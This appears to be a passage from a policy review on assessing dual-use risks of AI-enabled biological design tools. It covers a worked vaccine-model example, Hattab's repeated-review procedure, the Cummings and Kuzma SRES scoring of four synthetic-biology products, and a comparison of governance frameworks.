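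The team promises in its proposal to "save millions of doses", so the reviewers ask how. A vaccination programme ships 10 million doses a year and loses 500,000 of them to heat. The team expects more stable proteins to prevent 250,000 of those losses. But better cool boxes would save 150,000 of the same doses anyway, so the model would add only 100,000. The reviewers put the chance that a new vaccine reaches clinics within ten years at 20%, which leaves an expected gain of 20,000 doses a year, still worth having but a small fraction of what the team promised.

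They then compare three versions of the project.

| Version | Expected doses saved per year | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| All data, open download | 20,000 | Moderate |
| All data, vetted users only | 15,000 | Low, if the vetting works |
| Private data left out, open download | 18,000 | Low |

Leaving out the private data reduces the expected number of doses by 2,000 and removes most of the concern, so the reviewers recommend it. Filtering works well here because outsiders don't have the data and can't simply add them back. The team also agrees in advance to limit the model to vetted users if tests after training reveal a capability of concern.

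When reviewers compare versions of one project, they only have to decide whether the extra 2,000 doses justify the extra risk. This avoids the hardest part of the integration step, which is deciding how many spoiled doses are as bad as a small chance of an epidemic.

The review could still miss an accident, because the risk factors Hanke and colleagues list are mostly about misuse. If the model wrongly predicts that a protein is stable, clinics might give people a vaccine that has stopped working. The panel would also need to ask what happens when the model is wrong and who would notice.

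### Repeating the review

*Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026), published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in December, offers practical steps to individual researchers, research groups and institutions. It adapts a three-phase procedure from existing oversight of biology. An institution first identifies work that may be dual use, then analyses its risks and benefits, and then repeatedly reviews the work and makes decisions.

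The first two phases correspond roughly to the first four components of the earlier proposal. The two proposals differ mainly in timing and audience. Hanke and colleagues focus on the moment before training and on the people who build models. Hattab also addresses researchers who use AI in their projects, which can change direction long after approval.

Repeat reviews need to be tied to specific events, or busy researchers will put them off. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (2021), which describes a web-based questionnaire for life scientists, suggests completing it for new research, after important changes or unforeseen results, and before publication. The vaccine team might pass its first review and later connect the model to an automated laboratory, which would count as an important change even if the model were the same.

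### Scoring public concern

In *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, Cummings and Kuzma (2017) made public concern part of the score. They developed eight criteria from interviews with experts about synthetic biology. A panel of 34 then scored four future products from 0 to 9 on each criterion. The panel included engineers, ecologists, lawyers and philosophers, and about half were academics.

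The products were engineered bacteria that extract metals from the ground (biomining), a microscopic robot made partly from living cells (cyberplasm), a revived passenger pigeon (de-extinction), and engineered microbes that supply crops with nitrogen. A higher score always means more concern, so the scheme counts a lack of benefit as a risk.

| Criterion | Biomining | Cyberplasm | De-extinction | Plant microbes |
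|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard to human health | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Hazard to the environment | 5.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Unmanageability | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Irreversibility | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Likelihood of commercial use within 15 years | 5.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Lack of benefit to human health | 6.0 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Lack of benefit to the environment | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
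| Expected public concern | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| **Average** | **4.79** | **4.54** | **5.44** | **5.03** |

Research on risk perception suggests that people worry most about things that are unfamiliar and hard to control. On that basis, Cummings and Kuzma expected de-extinction to score highest and biomining lowest. De-extinction came first, but cyberplasm came last, probably in part because the experts doubted that anyone would sell it. The two products that Cummings and Kuzma had classed as uncontrollable got the two highest averages, so control seemed to matter more than familiarity, although four cases are too few to establish this.

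The averages include criteria for lack of benefit and commercial use, so they do not rank the products by danger. Without the two criteria for lack of benefit, plant microbes would come first, with an average of 5.00 against 4.86 for de-extinction. De-extinction came first largely because the experts thought the pigeon would do little good. Without the criterion for commercial use, cyberplasm would rise from last place to a virtual tie for second. The experts also disagreed a lot. Standard deviations on single criteria ranged from 1.4 to 2.2 points, while the highest and lowest averages differ by only 0.9 points.

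Public concern is the least reliable of the eight measures, because the experts were guessing how other people would feel. It also fits poorly into an average with physical hazards. If an advertising campaign cut the expected concern about de-extinction from about 6 to 2, the average would fall by half a point and de-extinction would drop to second place, even though the birds would be no easier to control.

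Public concern still belongs in an assessment, because people may refuse a useful product or object for good reasons that experts overlooked. Reporting it separately and using it to decide whom to consult is better. Interviewees discussed values and public engagement more for the unfamiliar products, and health and environmental data more for the familiar ones. An assessor of an AI-run laboratory might therefore hold public meetings early, before much data is available.

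Cummings and Kuzma recommend their scheme for screening and setting research priorities, but advise caution in using the scores for current decisions. Its most useful feature for AI may be the experts' ratings of their confidence in each answer, which most scoring methods for AI tools don't include.

### Objections to weighing benefits

A developer can easily promise that a model will lead to a cure, while a reviewer who wants to show that the model is dangerous may have nothing to test. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that clear criteria for benefits remain underdeveloped throughout the life sciences. They would require developers to name a specific use and a date, which makes empty promises harder. But this favours applied work, because a team proposing a general protein-structure predictor might struggle to name one near-term use in public health, even if researchers could eventually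 find hundreds. Reviewers could accept a less specific benefit when the risk is low and demand more detail as the risk rises.

Others object to treating benefits only as a counterweight to risk. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, call risk-focused governance reactive and want policymakers to promote benefits actively, including through targeted investment. Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, reject the idea that innovation and security must conflict. They would judge a project by whether it solves an existing research problem, builds in security from the start, advances innovation while reducing the highest risks, and brings scientists and security specialists together.

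One of their examples is a standard record of which tool and which inputs produced a biological design. It would help scientists reproduce each other's results and help investigators trace a harmful design. Funders should look for projects like this, but the four questions are less useful when a safeguard reduces benefits, as filtering did in the vaccine example. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) addresses this trade-off more directly by considering how proposed safeguards would affect beneficial research as well as risk.

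Reviewers may also lack the necessary expertise. Hanke and colleagues concede that few people know enough about AI, biosecurity and national security together. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) recommends training for committee members, a national advisory panel for difficult cases, and quicker review of low-risk projects. A national panel would gain experience faster than university committees. If 1,000 new models appeared each year at 100 universities and 3% needed a review, a national panel would see 30 cases a year, while the average university committee would see one about every three years, too few to learn from.

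Private developers are harder to oversee. According to CSET, the United States oversees research mainly through federal funding, which leaves gaps in the regulation and visibility of other research. Companies could set up their own ethics boards, as Hanke and colleagues suggest, but a board may hesitate to delay a product that pays its members' salaries. Insurers, investors and those who control access to sensitive datasets could require an outside review. A company with its own money and data could still avoid such a review unless the law required one.

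University researchers also have a conflict of interest, because the lead scientist would usually be the one to report that a project needs a review, and reporting it could delay the work and reduce its funding. Existing rules can also let researchers or their institutions decide whether a review is needed. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) examined projects that fell outside mandatory review under the American policies of 2014 and 2024, even though both policies recognised that such projects could be of concern. A funder that checked every application against the two triggers would rely less on scientists to report their own projects.

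If a review is slow, developers may move to a country with weaker oversight, and if its triggers are too broad, harmless models will be delayed along with dangerous ones. Hanke and colleagues therefore want narrow triggers and quick decisions.

### How the methods meet the criteria

| Criterion | Hanke and colleagues' review | Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Democratisation | Partly, through planned openness | No separate measure |
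| Needed skill | No separate measure | No separate measure |
| Vulnerability | Partly, through abilities that defeat existing safeguards | No separate measure |
| Governability | Covered by access and release plans | Covered by unmanageability and irreversibility |
| Magnitude of consequences | Pandemic-scale harm first | Health and environmental hazards |
| Existing countermeasures | Planned safeguards lower the score | Partly, through unmanageability |
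| Accidents and misuse | Mainly misuse | Mainly unintended harm |
| Interaction | Mentioned, with no separate measure | No separate measure |
| Stated baseline | Existing open models and methods | No separate measure |
| Revision | Conditions for action after testing | Can be updated as a product develops |
| Stated uncertainty | Likelihood of each capability | A confidence rating for every score |
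| Benefits | A full component | Two of the eight criteria |
| Link to decisions | Recommended safeguards, voluntary at first | Priorities for research and discussion |
| Comparable results | Two reviewers and a shared registry proposed | Common scales, one panel |

The early review covers benefits and baselines better than most of the other frameworks, but nobody has yet shown that different panels using it would reach the same conclusions. Hanke and colleagues suggest testing it on hypothetical or historical cases. An anonymous registry of decisions would later show where reviewers disagree.

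Hattab's three phases are a procedure for institutions, so how well they meet most of the criteria depends on what reviewers ask in the second phase. The procedure's clearest advantage is repeated review. A university could combine it with the detailed risk and benefit factors by using those factors in the second phase and repeating the analysis whenever a project changes.

The assessment of accidents needs the most additional work. Cummings and Kuzma's scheme covers unintended harm from finished products, but not how often laboratories make mistakes while developing them. Sudarshan and Hersman's registry could eventually supply that error rate if it also records how many experiments the laboratories carried out.
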